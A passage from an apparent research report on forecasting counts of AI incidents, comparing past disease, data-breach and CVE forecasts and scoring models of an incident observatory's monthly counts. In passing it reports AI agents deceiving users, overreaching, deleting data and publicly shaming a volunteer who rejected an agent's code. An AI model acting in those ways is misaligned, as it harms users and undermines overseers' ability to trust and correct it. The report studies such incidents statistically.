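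Roberts and colleagues checked their own model by fitting it to part of the epidemic and predicting the rest.

| Fitted to cases up to | Period forecast | Forecast cases | Actual cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2007 to 2023 | 6.8 | 18 |
| 2008 | 2009 to 2023 | 2.9 | 12 |
| 2010 | 2011 to 2023 | 1.6 | 6 |

All three forecasts came from a smooth curve fitted to the epidemic's decline, and all were too low because the curve missed a small rise between 2008 and 2011. If 6.8 had been the right mean, a Poisson count would have reached 18 only about once in 4,000 tries. Models of the same epidemic that assumed many silent carriers gave forecasts that were far too high.

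Roberts and colleagues now estimate a 48% chance of no further UK cases and expect an average of 2.7 further cases. Replacing their incubation curve with one that allows more very long delays raises the average to 6.6, although both curves fit the past data.

### COVID-19

Forecasts of COVID-19 provide a much better record, because researchers collected them before anyone knew the outcome. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub opened in April 2020. By May 2022 it held over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

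*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models' forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths over 79 weeks. The comparison included a no-change baseline, which predicts that deaths will stay at last week's number and bases its uncertainty on past weekly changes. The score penalises forecasts for wide intervals and for outcomes that fall outside them.

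An ensemble that combined all eligible models had 39% less error than the baseline, the best result among the 28 models. It produced the most accurate forecast less often than any other model, but it ranked in the top half more than 75% of the time. Nine of the other models did no better than the baseline. Using more types of data did not guarantee accuracy, since three of the seven best individual models used only cases, hospital admissions and deaths.

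The models were also overconfident. A 95% interval should contain the outcome 95% of the time, but none of the 28 models reached that rate, and half fell below 80%. The no-change baseline reached 88%, and only three models, including the ensemble, did better.

Accuracy fell quickly as forecasts extended further ahead. Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. The two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead in every state had 2.9 to 4 times the one-week error, mostly because they had not allowed for large rises in deaths. Models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In some waves, such as those in North Dakota and Florida, even the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome less than 80% of the time.

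Forecasters used Farr's law again in 2020. *COVID-19 pandemic and Farr's law* forecast that cases and deaths worldwide would fall significantly by 10 June. An early model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle, likewise assumed that deaths would fall as fast as they had risen. *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling* explains that actual declines took longer, so the model underestimated total deaths. The assumption had looked reasonable because some places, including Wuhan, had seen a roughly symmetrical curve early on.

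### Data breaches

Thefts and leaks of personal data resemble AI incidents more closely than diseases do, because the count depends on companies noticing and disclosing them. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, asked whether breaches in the United States were becoming more frequent or larger, as many security companies claimed. They used a public list kept by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a California nonprofit, and analysed the 2,253 breaches with a known number of exposed records.

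They fitted negative binomial models to the daily counts, trying increasingly complex curves for the mean. They compared the curves using a criterion that penalises extra coefficients, and the simplest, a constant, scored best for both malicious and careless breaches. Breach sizes showed no trend either. *Data breach trends in the United States* had reported rising yearly numbers from the same list for 2005 to 2010, but this apparent growth disappeared once the series covered ten years.

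One supporting argument is less convincing. A security company had reported a 62% rise in breaches between 2012 and 2013, and Edwards and colleagues say that their model, which has no trend, produces a rise that large in 14% of year-to-year comparisons. But if days are independent, their published daily rates imply about 206 breaches a year with a standard deviation of 16, and a 62% rise would happen less than once in 10,000 comparisons. Clustering within single days mostly averages out over a year, so large yearly changes require a cause that lasts for months, such as a new disclosure law.

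They also published dated forecasts for malicious breaches, starting in September 2015.

| Records exposed in one breach | Chance within one year | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 million | 54% | 89% |
| At least 80 million | 10% | 26% |
| At least 130 million | 6% | 16% |

Within those three years, Yahoo disclosed breaches of 500 million and then more than a billion accounts, and Equifax disclosed one affecting about 147 million people. The forecast had given a 16% chance of at least one such breach, which implies only a 1.4% chance of two or more if such breaches arrive independently. The model probably underestimated the chance of very large breaches. Edwards and colleagues had noticed that it fit poorly above a million records, and had warned that its forecasts would become less accurate over time.

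The forecast that the frequency of breaches would stay constant cannot be scored on the original list, because Privacy Rights Clearinghouse has changed it. The list had 4,571 breaches in September 2015. The current version, *Data Breaches*, draws on notifications to government agencies and had 40,116 in November 2026.

A separate count of data breaches by the Identity Theft Resource Center, another nonprofit, reached a record in 2016. IT Business Edge's *Data Breach Numbers Hit Record Highs in 2016* quotes the Center's president, who could not tell whether breaches had surged or more states had begun publishing them. Security Boulevard's *Five Years of US Privacy Breach Data Tell a Story* (2026) gives the Center's later totals as 1,859 in 2021, 1,798 in 2022, 3,202 in 2023, 3,152 in 2024 and 3,322 in 2025, and describes them as a "five year acceleration". Nearly all the growth came between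 2022 and 2023, when the total rose 78%. A forecaster who expected the same rise the next year would have predicted about 5,700 breaches in 2024, compared with the 3,152 reported.

### Software vulnerabilities

FIRST publishes a yearly forecast of new entries in the CVE list of software flaws. Its 2026 forecast failed in September. Quinn (2026) reviews its recent record in *CVE Count Could Hit 100,000 This Year, Warn Researchers*. The 2024 forecast was more than 6,000 entries too low. For 2025, FIRST predicted 41,000 to 50,000 entries, and just over 49,100 appeared. The central forecast for 2025 was off by about 7.5%, according to SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026).

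FIRST used a new model for 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) gives a median forecast of 59,427 CVEs, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, or about half to twice the median.

In May, *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) reported that entries were 46% above the February forecast. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (APNIC, 2026) and *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (Salivio, 2026) repeated the figure. But Gamblin had compared the count with a February total of 43,757, not the published median.

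| | CVE entries for 2026 |
|---|---|
| February total in Gamblin's comparison | 43,757 |
| FIRST's published median in February | 59,427 |
| January to April count, multiplied by three | 60,879 |
| Gamblin's revised forecast in May | 65,632 |
| Count by 13 November | 100,222 |

Measured against the published median, the first four months were almost exactly on course. The large error came afterwards.

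Gamblin attributed the early excess mainly to two organisations that assign CVE numbers. GitHub had started numbering old flaws that lacked CVE numbers, and its entries rose from 785 in early 2025 to 4,313 in early 2026. Entries from VulnCheck, a security company, rose from 26 to 837. Together, these increases account for about two thirds of the 6,420 entries above the lower forecast. Gamblin concluded that coverage had grown and that software had not become less secure, and expected GitHub's growth to level off once it had numbered the old flaws.

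That was a reasonable reading of four months of data, but the revised model assumed that conditions would stay the same. It projected 5,499 entries for August, while Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 10,740. Google's figures run higher than Gamblin's, by 18% in January, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap. A VulnCheck researcher quoted in *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) attributes most of this year's surge to people using AI to search for flaws.

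If August's pace held for the rest of the year, the total would be about 117,000, just inside FIRST's interval. Another tally in Cornelißen's article had reached 97,664 by 14 November and would end the year near 114,000. Whether the interval contains the outcome could therefore depend on which tally is used. FIRST's medians for the following years already look too low. *Cybersecurity teams brace for surge in global CVEs in 2026* (Williams, 2026) gives them as 51,018 for 2027 and 53,289 for 2028, with an upper bound near 193,000.

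A sharp fall in the count can be equally misleading. In November 2025, there were 25% fewer CVE entries than in November 2024. Gooding (2025), in *November CVEs Fell 25% YoY, Driven by Slowdowns at Major CNAs*, traces the fall to a few large publishers, one of which had slowed down during an internal migration.

### Human judgement and AI forecasters

People can also forecast by judgement, without committing to one model, but their record on AI is mostly about capabilities. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, AI experts and people with strong forecasting records both underestimated how quickly AI would improve on several benchmarks. Those questions were about what AI systems could do, not how many incidents a database would record. The institute's expert panel also forecasts adoption and economic effects, but a good forecast of how many people will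 use AI is at most a forecast of exposure.

AI systems can now forecast about as well as skilled people on general questions. In summer 2026, a comparison of bots and professional forecasters by Metaculus, a forecasting platform, ended in a statistical tie. A second opinion on a forecast is therefore easy to get. But the tie doesn't show how well either group would forecast incident counts, which can depend on how many reports are still waiting for an editor.

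Forecasts of COVID-19 are a closer parallel. In six surveys described in *Chimeric forecasting*, volunteers on Metaculus and a similar platform, Good Judgment Open, predicted weekly US cases and deaths. The questions matched the Forecast Hub's as closely as possible, so that people and models could be compared on the same outcomes. The same design would work for an incident database if everyone agreed on how to count incidents and on what date to take the total.

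### Which errors recur

The next table compares central forecasts with outcomes, and adds the projection of steady doubling for the Loss of Control Observatory.

| Forecast | Central forecast | Outcome | Outcome divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AIDS cases, Farr's law | 200,000 | Over 500,000 by late 1995 | Over 2.5 |
| Future UK vCJD cases, from 2010 | 390 | Fewer than 10 so far | Under 0.03 |
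| CVE entries in 2025 | 45,500 | 49,100 | 1.08 |
| CVE entries in 2026 | 59,427 | 100,222 by 13 November | 1.7 so far |
| Observatory incidents in June 2026 | 1,300 | 158 | 0.12 |

The errors go in both directions, so these cases don't justify a general adjustment up or down. The direction of the error depends more on the assumption behind the forecast.

Extrapolating growth gives forecasts that are too high when the growth stops. This happened with the Observatory's steady doubling and with the straight-line forecast for HIV in Japan. The COVID-19 models had a milder version of this error in both directions, since their forecasts continued a rise or fall for some time after it had ended.

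Forecasts that assume a harm will decline as fast as it rose tend to be too low, because many harms decline more slowly. A forecaster might make this mistake with AI incidents when the count rises after a viral story. Reports of drug side effects follow no single curve after a drug's launch, which is another reason not to assume symmetry. The Observatory's own count fell by about half between March and June and then almost doubled in July.

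Changes in how harms are counted are harder to anticipate, and they can make it impossible to judge a forecast. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's list grew almost ninefold in eleven years, partly because it gained new sources, so a forecast based on the old list can't be checked against the new one. Anyone forecasting AI incidents should save the counting rules with the forecast and say what happens to the forecast if those rules change.

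### How far the comparison goes

Most of these cases are well known because the forecasts failed. Suppose that one early forecast in ten misses by a factor of two or more, and that a miss is ten times as likely as a success to become the subject of a later paper. Misses would then make up 53% of the published cases. Three of the five cases in the table above are such misses, but the true share among early forecasts could be far smaller.

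Complete records avoid most of this problem. The Forecast Hub stored every submitted forecast, though Cramer and colleagues scored only models with enough submissions. They also caution against judging models only at turning points, because that would reward a model that constantly predicts sudden changes, most of which never happen. FIRST's yearly forecasts are also an unselected but short record. All three recent outcomes were above the central forecast. If each year's outcome were equally likely to fall above or below it, three in a row would fall above it one time in eight.

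Diseases also differ from AI incidents in how their counts grow. An infected person can infect others, and AIDS and vCJD have incubation periods of years. When an AI agent deletes a file, the harm is immediate and doesn't spread to other agents, although a post about it may prompt more posts. Breaches and software flaws are more similar to AI incidents because their counts also depend on discovery and disclosure. Only a few series are therefore comparable, and AI tools contributed to the largest recent forecast error in one of them.

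These cases are too few to calculate how often early forecasts fail, but they can provide a check on the width of a forecast interval. FIRST has more than 25 years of CVE data, yet its one-year forecast still ranged from half to double the median, and the outcome may fall close to the upper limit. A narrower one-year range based on ten months of AI incidents would need a specific justification.

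## Producing and checking a forecast

Once the recent months have been corrected for late reports, producing a forecast takes seven steps:

1. Write down the question: what counts, according to which source, in which period, and when the answer will be read.
2. Calculate a naive baseline, such as no change.
3. Fit a few models that describe different futures.
4. Give each model a weight.
5. Widen the result to allow for changes in reporting and for new releases.
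6. Publish the interval with a date on it.
7. Score the forecast when the count arrives, and keep the score.

The first six steps come before the outcome is known, because each involves choices that hindsight would distort. The example uses the Observatory's winter counts. In March 2026 the series consisted of 65 incidents in the first 32 days, 314 in the next 88 and 319 in the last 32. The task is to forecast June and July.

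### Writing the question

One workable question is "How many unique incidents scoring 5 or more will the Observatory report for 1 to 30 June 2026, in the first total it publishes by 30 September?"

Each part of the question prevents a later dispute. Naming a calendar month stops anyone from choosing a more striking window afterwards, such as the 30 days to 7 August. The deadline has to leave time for the figures to be published. The June and July totals appeared in the release of 28 August, so a question that closed at the end of July might have expired unanswered. The source has to give an exact figure. The News International and the OECD's monitor gave July's total only as "more than" or "over" 300, while Sina gave 306 for July and 158 for June.

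The question also needs a rule for changes of method. Most of the incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted only just passed the scoring threshold, so a stricter scoring model could lower the count by more than any sensible interval would cover. It is better to void the question if the Observatory announces new scoring, or to publish a second forecast for that case.

### Four models

The flat model is also the baseline. It keeps the rate at its last value, 10 incidents a day, and gives 300 incidents for June and 310 for July. The exponential model continues the winter's growth, which had a doubling time of 52 days, and gives 1,300 for June and 2,020 for July.

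Damped growth lies between them. It assumes that growth continues but weakens by a fixed proportion each month:

expected count after h months = current level × exp[g(φ + φ² + … + φ^h)]

Here g is the current monthly growth in logarithms, and φ is a damping factor between 0 and 1. With φ = 1 the model is exponential, and with φ = 0 it is flat. The winter's growth of 49% per 30 days makes g = 0.398. The middle of June comes 3.7 such months after the middle of the last window, and for a fractional h the sum in brackets is

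φ(1 − φ^h) / (1 − φ)

With φ = 0.7, this comes to 1.71, so the count grows by a factor of exp(0.398 × 1.71) = 1.97, to about 590 in June. The forecast for July is 660. The curve would eventually level off at 2.5 times the late-winter rate.

The change-point model from the section on Bayesian methods gives the rate a 20% chance of jumping to a new value each month. By June the rate has had three chances to jump, so the probability that it hasn't changed is 0.8³, or 51%. New rates are mostly lower than the late-winter one, which brings the median down to about 220 in June and 200 in July.

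### Weighting them

Ideally, the weights would come from a backtest, in which the forecaster fits each model to data up to a past date and compares its forecast with what followed. The winter series allows one small backtest, predicting the last window from the other two.

| Model | Forecast for 9 February to 12 March |
|---|---|
| Flat | 114 |
| Damped growth, φ = 0.7 | 160 |
| Exponential growth | 200 |
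| **Recorded** | **319** |

All three forecasts are too low, and exponential growth comes closest. A forecaster who weighted the models by this result would have put most of the weight on exponential growth just before it failed. One backtest shows only which model best predicted the last few weeks, and a series with a single growth spurt has no second one on which to test the models.

Equal weights are a reasonable default without a useful record. They also suit an example written after the outcome, because they prevent the writer from favouring the model that turned out to be most accurate. The combined forecast gives each of the four models a 25% chance of being right. It averages their probability distributions rather than their central numbers, so it includes the possibility of both 100 and 1,300 incidents.

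### Allowing for reporting and releases

Sampling error alone would give the flat model a 90% interval of about 250 to 350 for June. That width would be right only if use, behaviour and reporting all stayed constant for three months. After many releases over the winter, a forecaster in March had good reason to expect more before July but could not know which would matter.

The series is too short to show how large such shifts usually are, so the allowance has to be based on another source. The example uses the width of FIRST's 2026 forecast of software flaws, which runs from about half to twice the median. It applies this width to the flat, damped and exponential models, and to the part of the change-point model in which the old rate continues.

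The combined forecast for June has a median of 450 and a 90% interval from 73 to 1,860. The interval is wide mostly because the models' forecasts differ, and narrowing it would require a reason to drop one of the models.

Two careful people could disagree about any part of this forecast except the counts and the arithmetic. The next table shows how the June forecast changes if some of the other choices change.

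| Judgement | Used here | Alternative | Effect on June's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damping factor | 0.7 | 0.5 or 0.9 | Damped model gives 430 or 950 instead of 590 |
| Monthly chance of a jump | 20% | 10% | Change-point median is 260 instead of 220 |
| Allowance for other changes | Half to double | Sampling error only | Flat model's 90% interval is 250 to 350 instead of 150 to 600 |
| Weights | 25% each | Flat 40%, change point 30%, damped 20%, exponential 10% | Combined median is 340 instead of 450, and the interval is 58 to 1,370 |

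A published forecast should list these choices next to the interval. It should also give the whole distribution, or at least several points on it, so that the scores below can be calculated.

### Three ways to score a forecast

Coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the interval, is easy to understand but doesn't account for width, so anyone can achieve high coverage by publishing very wide intervals.

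The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the count that occurred. Higher is better, and the score for a count is never above zero. Doubling the probability given to the count that occurred raises the score by ln 2, or about 0.69.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, takes distance into account:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

Here y is the recorded count, X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, and E means the average. The first term measures how far the forecast is from the outcome. The second term rewards spread, so that forecasters gain nothing by overstating their certainty. The score is measured in incidents, and lower is better. For a single-number forecast, the CRPS is the absolute error.

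Suppose a narrow forecast gives 25% to a count of 10, 50% to 12 and 25% to 14, while a wide one gives 20% each to 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16. If the count is 14, the narrow forecast's log score is ln 0.25, or −1.39. Its average distance from 14 is 0.25 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 = 2, and two random draws from it differ by 1.5 on average, so its CRPS is 2 − 1.5/2 = 1.25.

| | Log score, count of 14 | CRPS, count of 14 | Log score, count of 16 | CRPS, count of 16 |
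|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow forecast | −1.39 | 1.25 | minus infinity | 3.25 |
| Wide forecast | −1.61 | 1.20 | −1.61 | 2.40 |

When the count is 14, the narrow forecast gets the better log score, and the wide one gets a very slightly better CRPS. When the count is 16, the narrow forecast gets an infinitely bad log score because it gave that count zero probability, while its CRPS reflects only how far it was from the outcome. Anyone who uses the log score should therefore give a little probability to every count that could occur.

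### June and July

The Observatory recorded 158 incidents in June and 306 in July. The last column averages the CRPS over the two months.

| Model | June median | June 90% interval | July median | Log score, June | Log score, July | Mean CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 300 | 150 to 600 | 310 | −6.3 | −5.8 | 64 |
| Change point | 220 | 15 to 545 | 200 | −6.2 | −6.3 | 57 |
| Damped growth | 590 | 295 to 1,180 | 660 | −10.0 | −7.4 | 290 |
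| Exponential growth | 1,300 | 650 to 2,600 | 2,020 | −17.6 | −15.8 | 1,160 |
| Combined, equal weights | 450 | 73 to 1,860 | 480 | −6.9 | −6.6 | 205 |

The two growth models failed badly, with neither month falling inside either model's interval. These misses are close to a single piece of evidence, because both forecasts date from March and both missed because the winter growth stopped in the spring. The same exponential model would have performed best in the February backtest.

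The other two models, the flat model and the change-point model, performed almost equally well. Both months' counts fell inside each model's 90% intervals. Summed over the two months, the flat model's log score is better by about 0.5, which means it gave the pair of outcomes 1.6 times as much probability. The change-point model ranks first on CRPS.

When two models perform this similarly, it takes a long time to tell which is better. If one model's true advantage in log score averages 0.2 a month, and the monthly difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, its average lead reaches two standard errors only after 25 months, even if the months are independent. Checking coverage is no quicker, since a forecaster whose "90%" intervals contain only 70% of outcomes will still capture both of the first two outcomes about half the time.

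The combined forecast did worse than its two best members because half its weight was on growth models. Each model had a weight of 25%, so the combined log score cannot be more than ln 4 (about 1.39) below the best model's. The CRPS has no such limit, because its penalty for probability placed far from the outcome grows with the distance.

The width of the forecast mattered more here than the choice between the flat and change-point models. If the flat model had included only sampling error, its score would have worsened from −6.3 to −14.1 in June and improved from −5.8 to −4.4 in July, when nothing seemed to have changed.

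### A hackathon forecast of the AI Incident Database

The most detailed public forecast of incident counts came from an AI forecasting hackathon in November 2025, where it won first place among more than 35 projects. The team forecast yearly totals for the AI Incident Database up to 2030 and split them among seven types of risk, using MIT's labels. The team also published its code, which makes the forecast much easier to check than most.

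The total comes from a Poisson regression on the year. The regression gives recent years more weight and has a "hinge" at 2021, where the growth rate can change. Because 2025 was still incomplete, the team divided the entries so far by the share of a year's incidents that had usually occurred by the same month. The 90% intervals come from simulations. The medians are 302 incidents for 2025, 438 for 2026 and 1,902 for 2030, which is growth of about 45% a year with no damping.

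The team backtested the model on three years, fitting it each time to the data before the year in question.

| Year | Recorded | Model | Model's error | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 91 | 7 | about 3 |
| 2023 | 149 | 120 | 29 | 21 |
| 2024 | 215 | 204 | 11 | 55 |
| **Mean** | | | **15.7** | **26.4** |

The baseline was closer in two of the three years, and the model's lower average error comes entirely from 2024. The team acknowledges this and argues that a model is useful when the count surges. That is fair, but the baseline was weak for a growing series. It multiplied the average of the last three years by recent growth. That average is centred two years before the forecast, so applying one year's growth leaves it about a year behind. Repeating the previous year's percentage growth would have given 227 for 2024, an error of 12 compared with the model's 11.

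The backtests also used information that a forecaster at the time would not have had. The team put the hinge at 2021 because it saw counts rise from about then, but someone forecasting 2022 from data up to 2021 could hardly have known that a lasting change had just begun. The counts also came from the database as it stood in 2025, after several years of late entries.

#### The interval

The team adjusted the width of its intervals until they fitted the backtest. With the width setting near 0.60, the intervals contained two of the three outcomes. At 0.686 they contained all three. The team kept that setting and called the result well calibrated and slightly conservative.

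The intervals were adjusted so that they would contain all three outcomes, so the fact that they do can't also serve as a test. Even without the adjustment, three out of three would be weak evidence, because intervals that contain only 70% of outcomes would contain all three about a third of the time. A proper test needs years that weren't used to set the width, and 2025 is the first.

The 2030 interval, from about 1,250 to 2,500, looks much too narrow for a forecast five years ahead. Its upper end is twice its lower end, while the upper end of FIRST's interval for a single year of software flaws is almost four times the lower end.

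#### No declines

After fitting the regression, the team adjusted the totals to remove dips and did not let any type of risk decline during the forecast period. But recorded counts can fall. In the team's own table, privacy and security incidents fell from 14 in 2023 to 12 in 2024, and socioeconomic and environmental incidents fell from 5 to 4. These counts are too small to show a trend. The recorded total can also fall if the editors have less time.

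A milder slowdown would also put the 2030 total below the 90% interval. If the count grows by 45% in 2026, as forecast, and the logarithm of the annual growth factor then shrinks by a fifth each year, that total would be about 1,050 instead of 1,902. The team expects the count to level off once AI is fully adopted and notes that the model assumes endless growth. Because the interval leaves out the possibility of levelling off, it describes only the uncertainty within one model, not the full uncertainty about the 2030 total.

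#### "6 to 11 times"

The headline claim was that incidents could increase 6- to 11-fold within five years. The calculation divides the ends of the 2030 interval by 215, the recorded total for 2024. The write-up describes 215 as the 2025 figure, but the median for 2025 in the team's table is 302.

| Starting point | Lower end of 2030 interval | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 215 (recorded for 2024) | 5.8 times | 11.6 times |
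| 302 (the team's median for 2025) | 4.1 times | 8.3 times |
| 362 (AI Index count for 2025) | 3.5 times | 6.9 times |

The forecast for 2030 is the same in each row. Measured from 2025, it implies a rise of roughly 4 to 8 times, a much smaller increase than readers who remember only the headline will expect. The team also calls the ends of the 90% interval the best and worst cases, although such an interval leaves a 10% chance of an outcome outside it.

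### How the hackathon forecast is doing

The forecast's median of 302 incidents for 2025 was 17% below the 362 in Stanford HAI's AI Index. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the AI Index has 233 incidents for 2024 and the hackathon data have 215, probably because the team could use only incidents with an MIT label. Scaling 302 up by 233/215 gives 327, which is 10% below the AI Index figure.

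That result is good for a yearly forecast but less impressive for one made in November, when most of the year was over. Booth (2026) reported that the first ten months of 2025 had already surpassed the whole of 2024. The 2025 figure was closer to a nowcast and had a typical problem of nowcasts, incomplete recent data. The team scaled up 2025's entries using earlier years whose late entries had already arrived, but many of 2025's late entries had not. It listed a correction for reporting delay as future work.

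Late entries have probably increased the error since then. Those in Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 may have raised the 2025 total to 403, which would make the unscaled median 25% too low.

The AI Incident Database's entry numbers allow a rough estimate for 2026. The last entry in Atherton's roundup to the end of January was Incident 1361, and by 21 September the database had reached Incident 1697, an increase of 336. In the May to July roundup, 61% of entries had a 2026 incident date. If that share holds for all 336, the database had about 210 incidents from 2026 by then. It had been adding about 1.5 entries a day since the start of August, and at that rate it would add another 150 by the end of the year. The 2026 count would then be 300 to 360, depending on how many of those 150 concern 2026.

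| | Hackathon median | Early count | Effect of late entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 302 | 362 | Forecast looks worse: 403 or more |
| 2026 | 438 | 300 to 360 at year's end (estimate) | Forecast looks better: needs about 80 to 140 more |

The same late entries therefore count against one forecast and in favour of the other. A reader who checks the 2026 forecast on 1 January 2027 will probably conclude that the model predicted too many incidents, while one who checks a year or two later may find the forecast nearly exact. Neither would be wrong, because the forecast did not specify a resolution date.

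If the early count for 2026 ends up near or below the early count for 2025, recorded incidents will have stopped growing for a year, which was almost impossible under the model because it did not allow declines. That would be only weak evidence about AI systems. The team notes that a single person compiled half of the database's reports, so one editor's schedule could produce a flat year.

Even the incident counts for the backtest years are still changing. In mid-September 2026, the AI Incident Database added entries that included a Kansas police officer's misuse of licence-plate readers, reported in 2022, and a knife attack in Zurich in October 2024.

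Checking the forecast would take little work. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page offers a complete download, a chart of incidents over time and a chart of reporting lag, the time between each incident and its first published report. That lag doesn't include the delay between a report's publication and the incident's entry in the database, so a forecaster also needs dated copies of the download. With those copies, the team could state now that it will judge its 2026 forecast by the number of incidents dated 2026 that have an MIT label and are in the database on, say, 31 March 2027. It could score the median and the interval on that day and keep the interval's width unchanged until it has scored several more years.

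## Estimating the chance of severe incidents

A monthly total counts a deleted folder the same as the loss of a company's whole database. Many readers of incident forecasts worry about something worse than either, which may not have happened yet. Hundreds of mild incidents help estimate the chance of a severe one only if the forecaster knows how the two are related.

### What the Observatory's scores measure

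Shaffer Shane and colleagues published the scores of the 698 incidents from October 2025 to March 2026.

| Score | Incidents | Share | Rubric, in brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 516 | 74% | Clear evidence, but partial, of minor behaviour, or with some doubts about credibility |
| 6 | 152 | 22% | Strong evidence of behaviour that is limited in scope |
| 7 | 29 | 4% | Strong, verifiable evidence of significant misalignment or notable covertness |
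| 8 | 1 | 0.1% | As for 7, but more severe, more strategic, or both misaligned and covert |
| 9 | 0 | 0% | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour |

Because the score combines severity with strength of evidence, a minor incident with a full transcript can outscore a disaster documented only by a cropped screenshot. A post with no transcript scores 0 under the scoring prompt. The highest score was a single 8, for an incident in which an agent published a blog post shaming a volunteer who had rejected its code. The gravest harm the paper describes, a murder-suicide that a lawsuit linked to a chatbot, must therefore have scored 7 or lower.

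The number of scores at the top of the scale also depends on the scoring model's instructions, under which a 9 should be "exceptionally rare". MIT warns that language models' ratings can cluster in part of a scale, which may have contributed to the large number of 5s.

The Observatory's separate harm score is a better guide, but it can't record a catastrophe because its answer format stops at "very high", one level below the rubric's top level of "catastrophic". The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* rates each incident in the AI Incident Database from negligible to catastrophic on 13 kinds of harm.

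*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation organisation METR, scores 44 cases separately for overreach and deception. Its scoring tiers are based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In five cases, the agent's deception could have fooled a user even on closer review. This proportion can't be used to estimate how common such deception is, because METR chose the most interesting cases from its own tests and took most of the others from company publications.

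### The rule of three

Suppose each detected incident independently has a chance p of scoring 9. The chance of seeing no 9s among n incidents is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. With 698 incidents and no 9s, the bound is 3/698, or about 0.4%. If p were any higher, a sample of 698 incidents would include at least one 9 more than 95% of the time.

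This bound is only weakly reassuring, because at July's pace of 306 incidents a month, a p of 0.4% would produce 1.3 incidents scoring 9 every month. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 would require 300,000 incidents with none scoring 9.

The rule also assumes that p stays constant. Shaffer Shane and colleagues warn against treating the current level of harm as stable. Agents mostly work with code and data, where backups often limit the damage, but the same behaviour would do more harm in a power grid or a payment system. InternetUA reported in September that the share of cases with more serious consequences had already risen, but gave no figures.

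The bound applies only to incidents that the Observatory detects. If incidents that deserve a 9 are a tenth as likely to be detected as milder ones, the bound on their share of all incidents rises to about 4%. If a kind of incident never leaves a public transcript, no number of mild incidents can bound its share. This is a particular problem for a score that requires covert behaviour, because users can't post about deception they haven't noticed.

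### Estimating a rate from zero or one event

An upper bound is not a forecast. To get a probability for the coming year, a forecaster can use the gamma prior from the change-point models. If severe incidents follow a Poisson distribution and their monthly rate has a Gamma(a, b) prior, then after k severe incidents in T months the distribution of the rate is Gamma(a + k, b + T). Its mean is

(a + k) / (b + T)

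so the prior acts like a earlier incidents in b earlier months. The chance of at least one severe incident in the next m months is

1 − [(b + T) / (b + T + m)]^(a + k)

The table gives this chance for the next 12 months after five months of data, the length of the Observatory's published score record. The last column shows the chance if one severe incident had occurred in those five months.

| Prior | Average rate under the prior | After no events | After one event |
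|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma(1, 0), flat | Undefined | 71% | 91% |
| Gamma(0.5, 0), Jeffreys | Undefined | 46% | 84% |
| Gamma(1, 12) | One a year | 41% | 66% |
| Gamma(1, 120) | One in ten years | 9% | 17% |
| Gamma(0.1, 12) | One in ten years | 5% | 44% |

The first two priors are standard choices for representing almost no knowledge of the rate. Under the flat prior, the upper 95% limit after no events is 3/T, the same as the rule of three.

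After five months with no severe incidents, the forecast chance of at least one in the next year can be anywhere from 5% to 71%, depending on the prior. Under Gamma(1, 120), those five months lower the chance only from 9.1% to 8.8%. A single incident would change the forecast much more, by an amount that also depends on the prior. Gamma(1, 120) and Gamma(0.1, 12) have the same average rate, yet one incident would roughly double the forecast under the first and raise it almost ninefold under the second. The rise is larger under Gamma(0.1, 12) because that prior puts most of its weight on rates near zero but some on much higher ones, and one incident would shift belief towards the higher rates.

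The prior therefore has to come from outside the series, for example from the record of similar technologies or from experts.

The Observatory gave only one incident a score of 8, which is 0.14% of the incidents it detected. The 95% interval for the rate of such incidents runs from 0.004% to 0.8%, or from one in 28,000 to one in 125.

### Extrapolating from smaller losses

Instead of counting only severe incidents, a forecaster can try to learn from the sizes of all of them. Many kinds of loss have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which huge events are rare but far more common than a bell curve would predict. The simplest version is a power law:

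P(loss > x) = (x₀ / x)^α, for losses above a threshold x₀

Under a power law, every tenfold increase in size makes an incident rarer by the same factor, 10^α. If α is 1, losses above $1 million are a tenth as common as losses above $100,000, which are a tenth as common as losses above $10,000. Forecasters can then use the frequent small losses to estimate how rare large ones should be. Another argument for this approach is that the obvious alternative, treating the largest loss so far as the worst possible, fails whenever a larger loss occurs.

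The usual estimate of α from n losses is

α = n / [ln(x₁/x₀) + ln(x₂/x₀) + … + ln(xₙ/x₀)]

with a standard error of about α/√n. Suppose a database has 30 incidents that each cost more than $10,000, and the estimate of α is 1. The 95% range is then 0.64 to 1.36. The chance that such an incident costs more than $10 million is 0.1% at the central estimate, but the range runs from 0.008% to 1.2%, a factor of about 140.

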